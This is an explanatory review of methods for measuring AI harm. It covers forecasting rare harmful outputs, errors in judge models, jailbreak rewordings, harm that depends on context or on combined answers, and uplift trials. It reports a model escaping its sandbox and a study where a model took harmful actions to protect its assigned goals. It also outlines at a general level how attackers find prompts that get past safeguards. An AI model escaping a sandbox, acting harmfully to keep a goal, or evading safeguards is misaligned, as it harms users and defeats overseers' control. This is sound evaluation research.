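### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer usually has hundreds or thousands of test prompts and expects millions or billions of real ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is the first large study of whether a small test can predict how bad the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. It starts from each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows a particular behavior. If the behavior is "the judge labels the answer harmful", this probability is R(x).

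The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It works like this:

1. The researchers estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
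4. They extend the line to the point where S(ψ) is 1/n and convert the score back into a probability. About one prompt in n should exceed that probability, so it serves as the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

Suppose the line puts the worst prompt in 100 at a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 at 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast is therefore about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. The theory supports a straight line for one common type of distribution, but nobody can tell from ten points whether the line continues.

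To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to obtain instructions for making it. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual worst. When they predicted the worst of 90,000 from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

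Across all the settings, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error for a safety limit. A simpler method, which fits a standard curve to all the prompts instead of the top ten, was too low 72% of the time.

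The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one of n answers shows the behavior when each prompt gets one answer:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The probability that at least one output is judged harmful can approach 1 over many attempts, even when every prompt has a low probability of eliciting such an output. An attacker with enough attempts can therefore succeed without finding a reliable jailbreak.

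### One harm, three quantities

In most of these forecasts, "the behavior" was one exact string. Jones and colleagues were concerned about a model giving useful instructions for making a dangerous substance, and they used three stand-ins for that harm.

| Stand-in | What the researchers calculated | Cost per prompt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | The probability of one fixed sentence of instructions | One forward pass | Misses the same instructions in other words |
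| Keyword | The probability of the most informative word in that sentence, given the words before it | One forward pass | Assumes an attacker can write the start of the model's answer |
| Sampled useful content | The share of sampled answers that contain the keyword anywhere | 100 to 500 full answers | Counts a warning that mentions the keyword |

The choice of stand-in affected the size of the probabilities and the kind of forecast error. Probabilities for exact strings were so small that a forecast could be wrong by a factor of 50 and still be within two percentage points of the truth. Probabilities for keywords were larger, so the researchers could forecast what share of prompts would exceed thresholds between 10% and 90%, but those forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average.

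With sampled content, the forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of only about 1.5, but that amounted to 17 percentage points. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time. A regulator who wants to know whether attackers can get instructions needs the sampled version, which has the weakest evidence. Jones and colleagues ran it on one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 10,000 prompts and only those substances for which the first 100 prompts had all failed at least half the time. The differences between the stand-ins therefore partly reflect differences between the experiments.

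Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a way to estimate the probability of useful content with less computation, and Angell and colleagues later used it to make forecasts from judged answers. They had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each of 309 requests, estimated how often each rewording produced harmful output, and used a random 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest rates among the rest. The predictions were close, but rewordings of the same request could fall on both sides of the split, so the "unseen" prompts were similar to those used to make the predictions.

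### Scoring estimates of rare events

To test a method for estimating rare events, researchers need cases where they know the true probability. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, created such cases with very small models of one, two and four layers. They fed these models random sequences of tokens and measured how often one chosen token was the most probable next token. They ran each case about 4.3 billion times to get reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then used each method to estimate those probabilities from about 65,000 runs, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton acknowledged that a developer worried about a single token could filter it out, and that realistic harms involve long outputs.

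They scored each estimate q of a true probability p with a formula called the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. Penalizing underestimates more heavily suits a safety test. But an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, and importance sampling often returns zero when it finds no examples. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite penalties by adjusting the estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester in practice doesn't have.

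In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) replaced the formula with one that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. When they rescored the methods on the same small models, the ranking depended on the penalty. With roughly equal penalties for errors in both directions, their new method scored best on two of the three models and tied on the third. With a heavy penalty for underestimates, an older method by Wu and Hilton scored best because it tends to overestimate.

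Before choosing an estimator, a regulator therefore has to decide how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm. Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates are evidence about risk, not certified bounds. Even their reference values are uncertain for the rarest events. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a relative standard error of nearly 50%.

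### When the judge is wrong

All of these methods estimate how often the judge labels an answer harmful, and judges make mistakes. Let p be the true harmful-output rate, m the judge's miss rate (the share of harmful answers it labels harmless) and f its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless answers it labels harmful). The judge catches a share 1 − m of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the others, so

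measured rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand. Even if the judge never misses a harmful answer, the measured rate is about 0.001001, a thousand times the true rate. A model that never wrote anything harmful would have a measured rate of 0.001. The two measured rates differ by only one in a million, and even with a billion answers, the random error in the measured rate would be as large as that difference.

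Misses have the opposite effect and weaken the zero-failure rule. If the judge flags nothing in n answers, the upper bound on p is about 3/n divided by 1 − m. With 3,000 clean answers and a judge that misses 95% of harmful ones, the bound is 2% instead of 0.1%. Miss rates that high do occur. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) reports that small judge models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, undercounted successful jailbreaks more than twentyfold. A small judge could still agree with a leading model on nearly four-fifths of the answers, because most answers were refusals, which are easy to agree on.

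If m and f are known, solving the equation for p corrects the measured rate:

p = (measured rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting the measured rate of harmful outputs for the judge's errors, using error rates estimated from answers that people have also labelled. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the safety threshold instead. If a regulator allows a true rate of α, the judge's measured rate should be below f + (1 − m − f)α, minus a margin for uncertainty about the judge and the sample, where f is the judge's false-positive rate and m is its miss rate.

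The margin for uncertainty about the judge's error rates can be larger than the rate of harmful outputs that the threshold allows. Suppose the threshold is 1%, the judge has a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and the false-alarm rate was estimated from 1,000 harmless answers labelled by people. A model exactly at the threshold would have 5.85% of its answers judged harmful, but uncertainty about the false-alarm rate alone lowers the passing mark to about 4.7% at 95% confidence. A perfectly safe model would have a measured rate of about 5%, so it would usually fail. This problem is much smaller at the 25% threshold that Feng and colleagues use to illustrate their method, but they still find that estimating the judge's errors makes the test noticeably weaker.

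The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on new answers as on the ones people labelled. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that contradict this assumption. On 859 answers that people had labelled, the judge missed 16.4% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. In the main test, which used other requests and a different set of models, it flagged only 18.65% of answers to jailbreak prompts. With the same error rates it would have flagged at least about 37.9% of them, so the correction gives an impossible true rate of minus 42%.

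Maple and colleagues warn against treating their absolute rates as precise and use them mainly to compare models. Comparisons can also be wrong if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's writing style than on another's. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for AI agents, where the judge reads long records of actions. It recommends correcting for judge error only when human-labelled examples cover the agent under test, and otherwise reporting a range of possible rates.

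Repeated sampling makes false alarms a bigger problem because one flagged answer is enough to count a prompt as broken. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 answers that StrongREJECT's judge had scored above 0.5. The checkers judged only 1,437 (22%) harmful, even though they did not require an answer's instructions to work. The attack most affected by false alarms tries up to 10,000 variations of a prompt. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of any attack before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

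Angell and colleagues used the same judge, with a cut-off of 0.75, and one of their models, Llama-3.1-8B, was also in the human check. Some of the requests counted in that model's 74.0% may therefore have produced no harmful answer. The human check doesn't show how many, because most of the answers in it came from jailbreak attacks, which Angell and colleagues didn't use.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time on answers that the first judge had already flagged. Those answers leave out the easy refusals, so the result doesn't mean that judges are close to chance on ordinary traffic. Taking a vote didn't solve the problem, because on some kinds of request almost all the judges agreed on the wrong verdict.

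Judges may also disagree because their instructions differ. Maple and colleagues note that published jailbreak studies count different things as success: an answer that doesn't refuse, one that makes a real attempt, or one that actually achieves the harmful aim. Their own rule counts an answer as harmful if it gives actionable help or treats the harmful behavior as acceptable, so an answer can count without giving actionable help. Some judges grade how bad an output is, but calculating the rate of harmful outputs still requires a cut-off.

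### Prompts that attackers choose

Even with a perfect judge, a harmful-output rate applies only to the distribution of prompts on which it was measured. Maple and colleagues gave eight open models 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The measured rate rose from 3.65% to 17.85% for requests about indiscriminate weapons and from 1.56% to 16.67% for requests about violent crimes.

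The measured rate also depended on the mix of jailbreak techniques. Role-play and template jailbreaks averaged 35.7%, while several other types, such as odd encodings, had rates of 12% to 15%. Including more role-play would have made the same models look more dangerous. Three of the eight models had lower rates on the jailbreak prompts than on the plain ones, perhaps because they detected the jailbreaks or failed to interpret them.

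Rewording a request can change the probability that the output is judged harmful, even if the new wording isn't a jailbreak. Angell and colleagues compared requests with harmless-looking rewordings and found that the estimated rates of harmful output often differed by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had a rate of about one in a million, and its worst rewording had a rate of 19%. A low rate for one wording is therefore poor evidence that other wordings of the same request have low rates.

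Forecasts have the same weakness. Jones and colleagues drew their test prompts and their "deployment" prompts from the same source, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applied their method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and scored each prompt by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Such errors arise when the larger set contains a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks, because extrapolating from the test set cannot reveal it.

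Attackers look for the rare prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Suppose one such prompt makes up one ten-millionth of ordinary traffic and gets a harmful answer half the time. It adds only 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the average rate of harmful answers, so a model with this weakness could still meet a limit of one in a million. An attacker who finds the prompt gets a harmful answer in two attempts on average. If the attacker posts it online, its share of traffic may soon grow far larger, and the measured rate will rise although the model hasn't changed.

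Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probabilities in live traffic and updating the forecasts as prompts change. This could warn a developer that a jailbreak is spreading, but not in time to stop an attacker who needs only one answer.

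## What limits on single outputs miss: context and combined answers

A limit on outputs is in some ways easier to apply when an attacker needs only one harmful answer, because there is a harmful answer for the judge to flag. But the judge's label h(x, y) depends only on one prompt x and one answer y. Often neither is harmful in itself, and any damage depends on who reads the answer, which machine runs it, or what other answers the reader has collected.

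In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued from such cases that, with a few exceptions, nobody can even ask whether an AI model is safe without first specifying where and how people will use it. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) cites Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, who argues similarly about software in general that a claim about a program's safety means nothing without the program's wider setting. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot that spills water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs care.

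One exception is memorized copyrighted text, which is a problem whatever the reader does with it. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed nonconsensual sexual images as another, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in the picture consented. They added that many developers sensibly refuse all nude images anyway, because people lose little when the harmless ones are refused too. Refusing to write any emails would block far too many useful ones. So a limit on outputs can work without context if people can do without the whole category.

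Narayanan and Kapoor argue against a safety limit on the grounds that a number measured on the model alone may not indicate how much harm will follow, but they do not reject the model-level safeguards that *AI safety is sometimes a model property* defends. Similarly, Singhal (2026) accepts in *The Conscience Fallacy* that keeping a model away from dangerous tools can lower risk, but argues that no check on a single component can show that the risk from the whole system is tolerable.

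### Advice that is safe for one reader

The clearest measurements of context dependence come from ordinary advice. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) compiled 48 questions on eight themes in health and personal finance, based on what people ask on Reddit, such as how to choose between paying off debt and investing. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, each listing 14 facts such as income, debts, health and family situation. The researchers kept three profiles for each vulnerability level in each theme.

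GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing the profiles. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for particular clients whose profiles it had read. The average scores were roughly as follows.

| Reader the judge considered | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
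| Generic user | 5 | 5 |
| Low-vulnerability client | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium-vulnerability client | 4 | 5 |
| High-vulnerability client | 3 | 3 |

The answers were the same in every row. If a regulator required an average score of at least 4, the models would pass when the judge scored the answers for a generic user and fail when it scored them for the most vulnerable clients.

The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. When the judge had a profile, its instructions allowed it to give highly vulnerable users one point less than the scoring rules suggested, and well-resourced users one point more. Up to half of the two-point drop could come from these instructions. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge's scores against human experts' scores, and they advise caution about the exact numbers. They are more confident in the direction because it was the same for all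 three models and both subjects. But one judge scored everything, so a bias in that judge would also produce a consistent direction.

Real users often mention their circumstances, which might let the model adjust its advice. To test this, the researchers added one, three or five facts from a profile to the question. They chose the facts using two rankings. Ten professionals per theme ranked the facts by importance for safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models per theme ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. The rankings largely agreed. On health themes, the two top-five lists shared 4.5 facts on average.

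With more facts in the question, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score the judge gave without the profile. More realistic prompts therefore didn't remove the need to tell the judge who was asking.

Someone who wants good financial advice has little reason to lie about being in debt, but someone planning a crime does have a reason to lie. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize. Vaccine researchers need to know this, and so might someone who wants to cause harm. The text of the question is the same in both cases, and the user can make up any explanation they give in the chat.

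Suppose one in 100,000 people who ask this question intends harm. If the judge labels the answer harmless, the label is correct for 99.999% of users and wrong for every attacker. If it labels the answer harmful, a filter based on its labels refuses 99,999 legitimate users for each attacker it stops. No judge that sees only the prompt and the answer can do better, because they don't distinguish attackers from legitimate users.

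### Commands and the machines that run them

The damage done by an AI agent's command depends on the system it runs on. A command that deletes every record in a database is routine on a test copy that a programmer is about to rebuild, but the same token sequence could destroy a company's customer records on a live system.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) therefore defines security as a relation between an action and its context. An action is secure only if it meets four conditions:

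- The agent is pursuing an objective that someone with authority has approved.
- The action serves that objective.
- The instructions came from a trusted source.
- Any information the agent passes on stays within the permissions that apply to it.

The same action can meet all four conditions on one occasion and break one of them on another. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) compares a permitted deletion with an identical one triggered by instructions an attacker planted in a document. It also points out that tests that clear the context between tasks cannot detect violations that depend on earlier events.

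*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), which is about agents that control robots, gives a formal definition of a danger that is invisible in the instruction. Let I be the instruction, K the agent's general knowledge and O what it observes around it. Let h be 1 if the information is enough to conclude that carrying out the instruction is unsafe, and 0 if not. The danger comes from the environment when

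h(I, K) = 0 and h(I, K, O) = 1

For example, someone asks a robot to turn on a switch. The switch powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. A judge with only the text of the request and the reply would have no reason to label either harmful.

Test designers have started to include the environment in which a model acts. *SABER* (2026) gives coding agents 716 tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated software projects, where each command makes a lasting change. An agent can fail by resetting an entire database when a small change would do, or by missing a restriction it could have found in the project's files. Sandboxes, which are supposed to keep such mistakes harmless, can also fail. According to Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its sandbox in July 2026 and compromised live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

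An agent may take many harmless steps before a harmful one, so researchers often count harm per task. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct goals it could preserve only by doing something harmful. They put 94 such conflicts into a simulated mailbox, where the model could read messages and act through software tools. They ran each conflict 20 times in each of three versions, for 1,880 runs per version, and a judge model labelled each run by its outcome.

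| What the model had at the start | Runs that ended in the harmful action |
|---|---|
| The relevant messages, and a statement that only the harmful action would save the goal | 45.3% |
| The relevant messages, but no statement about what to do | 25.4% |
| An unopened mailbox | 2.8% |

The 2.8% might suggest that the model usually refused. In fact, 84% of the runs with an unopened mailbox ended without either the harmful action or a refusal. Jaipersaud and Creager separate the two explanations with a simple identity:

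harmful-action rate = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

With an unopened mailbox, the model reached a decision in 16% of runs, so about 17.5% of its decisions must have been harmful to give the overall rate of 2.8%. A more capable model that reached a decision in 90% of runs, with the same share of them harmful, would have a harmful-action rate of nearly 16% even though it was no more inclined to do harm. A limit based on the 2.8% would therefore depend partly on the model failing to reach a decision in most runs.

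The figure also depends on the unit counted. If each run contained 20 commands and a harmful run contained one harmful command, 2.8% of tasks would be 0.14% of commands. A developer could then meet a 1% limit by counting commands instead of tasks. Labelling a run by its ending can also hide harm. Jaipersaud and Creager counted a run as a refusal if the model attempted the harmful action early and declined later, but on a live system the early attempt might already have done the damage.

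The form of the answer mattered too. In a separate test, the researchers put all the facts in one prompt and asked the model what it would do next. It chose the harmful action in 47.8% of responses when it described its next step in a sentence, and in 73.8% when it had to issue that step as a tool command. Testing only this model's written answers would have understated how often it acted harmfully.

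These figures are for one model in invented situations, and the study did not compare test systems with live ones. One of the researchers checked 30 randomly chosen runs by hand and agreed with the judge on 25. Disagreement on a sixth of the runs is large compared with a rate of 2.8%, so the exact rate is uncertain.

Uplift measures how much a model increases a person's ability to do damage, so it doesn't apply when an agent causes harm that nobody is using it to cause. The person who assigned the goal may even be the victim. A limit on this kind of harm has to apply to something else, such as the number of harmful actions per task or the damage they cause. If a criminal directs the agent, uplift applies as usual, because the agent is helping someone cause harm.

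### Acceptable answers that add up

A judge can correctly label every answer harmless, yet the reader can still end up with knowledge that the developer meant to withhold. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem with an "inferential adversary", who wants to learn a forbidden fact and can work it out from several permitted answers. Most tests assume an attacker who wants the model to produce a forbidden text, so each answer either succeeds or fails. The paper instead measures success by how much the answers change the adversary's beliefs.

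Let p_before be the probability that the reader gives to the correct forbidden answer before asking the model anything, and p_after the probability after reading all its replies. The leakage is

leakage = p_after × ln(p_after / p_before)

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

| p_before | p_after | ln(p_after / p_before) | Leakage in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
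| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The reader's belief rises ninefold in both of the top two rows, so the logarithm is the same. Multiplying by p_after makes the leakage a hundred times larger for the reader who ends at 0.9. That reader has nearly found the answer, while the one who ends at 0.009 still has almost no idea what it is. In the bottom row, the reader also ends at 0.9 but was already fairly sure, so the measure attributes little leakage to the model.

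When a question has several forbidden answers, the formula adds up the leakage for each. It does not count any confidence the reader gains in permitted answers. A reader who becomes certain of a harmless wrong answer has gained information in the usual mathematical sense, but a developer has no reason to prevent that.

In tests with multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, a reader that combined acceptable answers gained more forbidden information on average than one that used a standard jailbreak. The reader was a language model, so the leakage was easy to calculate from the probability it assigned to the correct option as its next token, which served as its belief. Nobody can read a person's beliefs this way, and choosing the right option in a quiz doesn't show that someone could carry out a dangerous task. Measuring that ability requires experiments with people.

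Glukhov and colleagues propose a limit on total leakage. The expected leakage, averaged over the replies the system might give, must be at most ε for every possible set of k questions and every reader in a stated collection. Unlike a harmful-output rate, this limit does not depend on a sample of prompts, because it covers the worst questions an attacker could choose. But it covers only k questions, and someone with ten accounts can ask ten times as many. A limit on one company's model also does not cover what the reader learns from another's.

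Checking every set of k questions is impossible in practice, so they prove a bound that builds on single questions. If no single question leaks more than ε, then

total leakage from k questions ≤ k × ε + D

where D measures how far the replies depend on each other. To see why D matters, suppose one reply contains a random number and another contains a safe's combination plus that number. Each reply alone reveals nothing about the combination, so ε could be zero, but anyone with both can subtract and open the safe. All of the leakage is in D. Glukhov and colleagues show that D is zero under certain assumptions, for example if there is a single true answer and every reply follows from it by a fixed rule.

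They also describe a system that would meet the limit for single questions. It gives the model's real reply with probability t and a blank the rest of the time. If L is the largest expected leakage from any single question, the system sets

t = ε / L

or t = 1 if ε is larger than L. Suppose L is 2 nats, D is zero and the developer wants total leakage of at most 0.1 nats over ten questions. Then ε is 0.01 and t is 0.005, so users get a real reply one time in 200. Blanks are useless to ordinary users, so the expected usefulness of the service also falls to 0.5% of what it was. If the developer applies the system to every prompt, this includes people who ask for recipes.

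A more selective system could spare the recipes, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that any system that meets the limit has a cost. For someone who wants to learn about a subject, the usefulness of a reply, also in nats, can't exceed the sum of three terms:

- the leakage limit ε
- the part of what the person wants to know that the forbidden knowledge does not settle
- the amount by which the reply makes a would-be attacker surer of permitted conclusions

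The middle term is large for a cook and small for a microbiology student whose questions overlap with an attacker's. The people who lose most are those who legitimately need nearly the same knowledge as an attacker.

The proof shows that safety and usefulness conflict even when filters are well designed. But it doesn't give developers a number to report, because calculating L would require listing the forbidden answers and then searching through every possible question and every reader in the collection.

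### What a judge would have to know

Defenders of output limits can reply that a better-informed judge would solve the problem in these cases. They could replace h(x, y) with a label that depends on the user's circumstances, the whole conversation or the full record of an agent's actions. The harmful-output rate would still be a probability that testers could estimate by sampling, but each sample would be more complicated.

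Testing across users is difficult because their circumstances can combine in so many ways. If each of the 14 facts in Kempermann and colleagues' profiles had only three possible values, there would be 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million, profiles. Testers can sample from these, but the result then depends on how common each kind of user is, just as the harmful-output rate depends on the mix of prompts. Kempermann and colleagues warn that covering the many combinations of users and situations may be intractable, and suggest starting with vulnerable people and high-stakes questions. Realistic tests would also need access to real conversations, which raises privacy problems.

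When testing an agent, each observation is a whole task. Even 1,880 runs without a harmful action would only show, by the rule of three, that the share of runs with one is below about 0.16%. A sceptic repeating the test would need the same files, messages and permissions as well as the same model. The judge would also have to read a long record without missing a single harmful command.

Reviewing whole conversations helps when answers become harmful in combination, although a patient attacker can spread questions over several accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that judging an account is easier than judging a single request. An account may contain hundreds of requests, and if an attack has already happened, investigators can use the attack as evidence of what the user intended. But this review may come too late to prevent the harm, so it is more useful for suspensions and prosecutions than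 for deciding whether to release a model.

Other defenders of output limits prefer not to guess at context. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, argues that a user's intent is hard to classify and that training should focus on whether the output is safe. A model trained this way can answer a sensitive question in general terms, without the details that would make the answer dangerous. *Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models are able to do, also favors hard limits that apply in every context, but lists knowledge with both good and bad uses as an unsolved problem. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested general answers to sensitive questions and concluded that keeping an answer abstract does not reliably make it safe, because answers without step-by-step instructions could still give actionable help.

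If a judge does use context, the context has to be hard to fake. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* proves that when attackers can imitate all the information a safeguard has about a legitimate user, any model that stays useful will give them at least a minimum amount of help. In the simplest case, a system that answers 90% of the professionals who give a certain explanation will also answer 90% of the attackers who copy it. The paper concludes that useful capability, reliable safety and open access cannot all coexist.

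A trusted credential can lower that minimum if it is hard to copy and predicts what the person will do with the answer. Wybitul proposes that users prove their identity or professional certification before a model answers questions in sensitive categories. Existing identity services charge less than $2 per user. Even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only about 0.85% of queries, by Wybitul's estimate. Nobody has tested the scheme as a whole. It would link people's names to what they ask, and it could shut out researchers in countries that do not issue the required certificates.

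## Uplift: what a model adds to what people can already do

A limit on uplift avoids having to decide whether any particular answer is harmful. Researchers give one group of people a task and a model, give a similar group the same task without the model, and compare how often each group succeeds. If H is the success rate without the model and HAI is the success rate with it, there are two simple ways to compare them:

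uplift ratio = HAI / H

uplift difference = HAI − H

Uplift can be measured as the ratio between success rates with and without the model, or as the difference between them, and the two measures can give different impressions. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of completing a very hard task from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the chance of completing an easier one from 10% to 50%. The ratio is 5 in both cases, but if 1,000 novices attempt each task, the model adds about 4 successes on the hard task and 400 on the easier one.

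Studies also report odds ratios. The odds are the number of successes for each failure, so a 50% success rate means odds of 1 and a 10% rate means odds of one ninth.

| Success without the model | Success with it | Ratio | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 | 0.4 points | 5 |
| 10% | 50% | 5 | 40 points | 9 |
| 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 40 points | 9 |

A fivefold limit on the ratio can never be broken on a task that more than 20% of people can already do, because the success rate can't exceed 100%. A limit on the difference can miss a tiny increase on a catastrophic task, which may matter a great deal. Calculating expected damage requires the difference, or the ratio together with the baseline.

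*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting definitions of "uplift". The research organization RAND uses the word for any improvement in human performance that comes from access to AI, the UK's AI Security Institute uses it for help to people trying to do harm, and OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next.

### Three conditions, and what to do with a zero

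Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio, U, because it is easy to understand and has no units. It works well for success rates but less well for points awarded by graders, which most of the company trials they reviewed measured. If graders give a plan for acquiring a weapon 40 points instead of 20, U is 2, but nobody knows whether the plan is twice as likely to work. The ratios also vary between trials of the same model. Anthropic reported a ratio of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on drafting such plans, and 1.5 when it tested the model again alongside its successors.

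Vaccaro and colleagues say that a trial needs at least three conditions:

- people working without AI, but with search engines and other ordinary tools
- the model working alone
- people working with the model

The model-only condition shows whether people contribute anything. Suppose people alone succeed 10% of the time, the model alone 60%, and people with the model 40%. U is 4, but the people with the model would have done better to copy its answers. If people later learn to do that, U will rise to 6 without any change in the model.

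When nobody succeeds without the model, H is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny, since the model has apparently made the impossible possible. But a rise from zero to 0.1% raises the same flag as a rise from zero to 50%. In a small trial, the zero may also be due to chance. If 5% of people could do the task unaided, a control group of ten would contain no successes about 60% of the time, and a single success in the group with the model would then make the measured ratio infinite.

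Their statistical advice reverses a common priority in science. Researchers usually worry most about announcing an effect that isn't real, but in a safety trial it is worse to miss one that is. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, for which they suggest a ratio of 5. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

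n = 13 × [H(1 − H) + HAI(1 − HAI)] / (HAI − H)²

A trial needs 28 people per group to detect a rise in success rate from 10% to 50%, but about 4,900 per group to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.5%. Almost nobody can presumably do the most dangerous tasks unaided, so trials of a fivefold limit would need the most people for those tasks.

*Principles and Guidelines* sets a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect. That level makes false alarms rarer, but trials would need about 50% more people to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect. A regulator who adopted the stricter level without enlarging the trials would miss dangerous models more often.

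Vaccaro and colleagues also object to reporting "no significant difference" as if it meant "no difference", because a trial with very few people will hardly ever find a significant difference. They recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers state in advance the largest uplift they would consider negligible and claim safety only if the data rule out anything larger. A small trial that would probably have passed under the usual practice then fails to show safety.

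### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial of hands-on biology began in June 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, half of them from biological subjects. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading models of the time, and the other 76 access to the internet with AI tools blocked.

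The participants had to complete five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus they made was harmless. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and nobody could coach them. The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

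| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| A typical task, from a statistical model of all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The result for the core tasks is null, and its interval excludes a fivefold uplift but not a doubling. Groups of this size are about right for detecting a rise from 5% to 25%, but Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and so few people finished in either group that the trial lost much of its power. The result is compatible with AI having lowered the success rate by about nine percentage points, raised it by about six, or anything in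 between.

Some results suggested a modest benefit. People with AI successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The estimate of 1.42 combines evidence from all five tasks and gives an 86% probability that AI helps with a typical one. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure they had registered in advance.

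The models ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could add, not what the companies' public services would have allowed. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, warn that companies sometimes report results only for models with safeguards switched on. Such a model can look much less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak.

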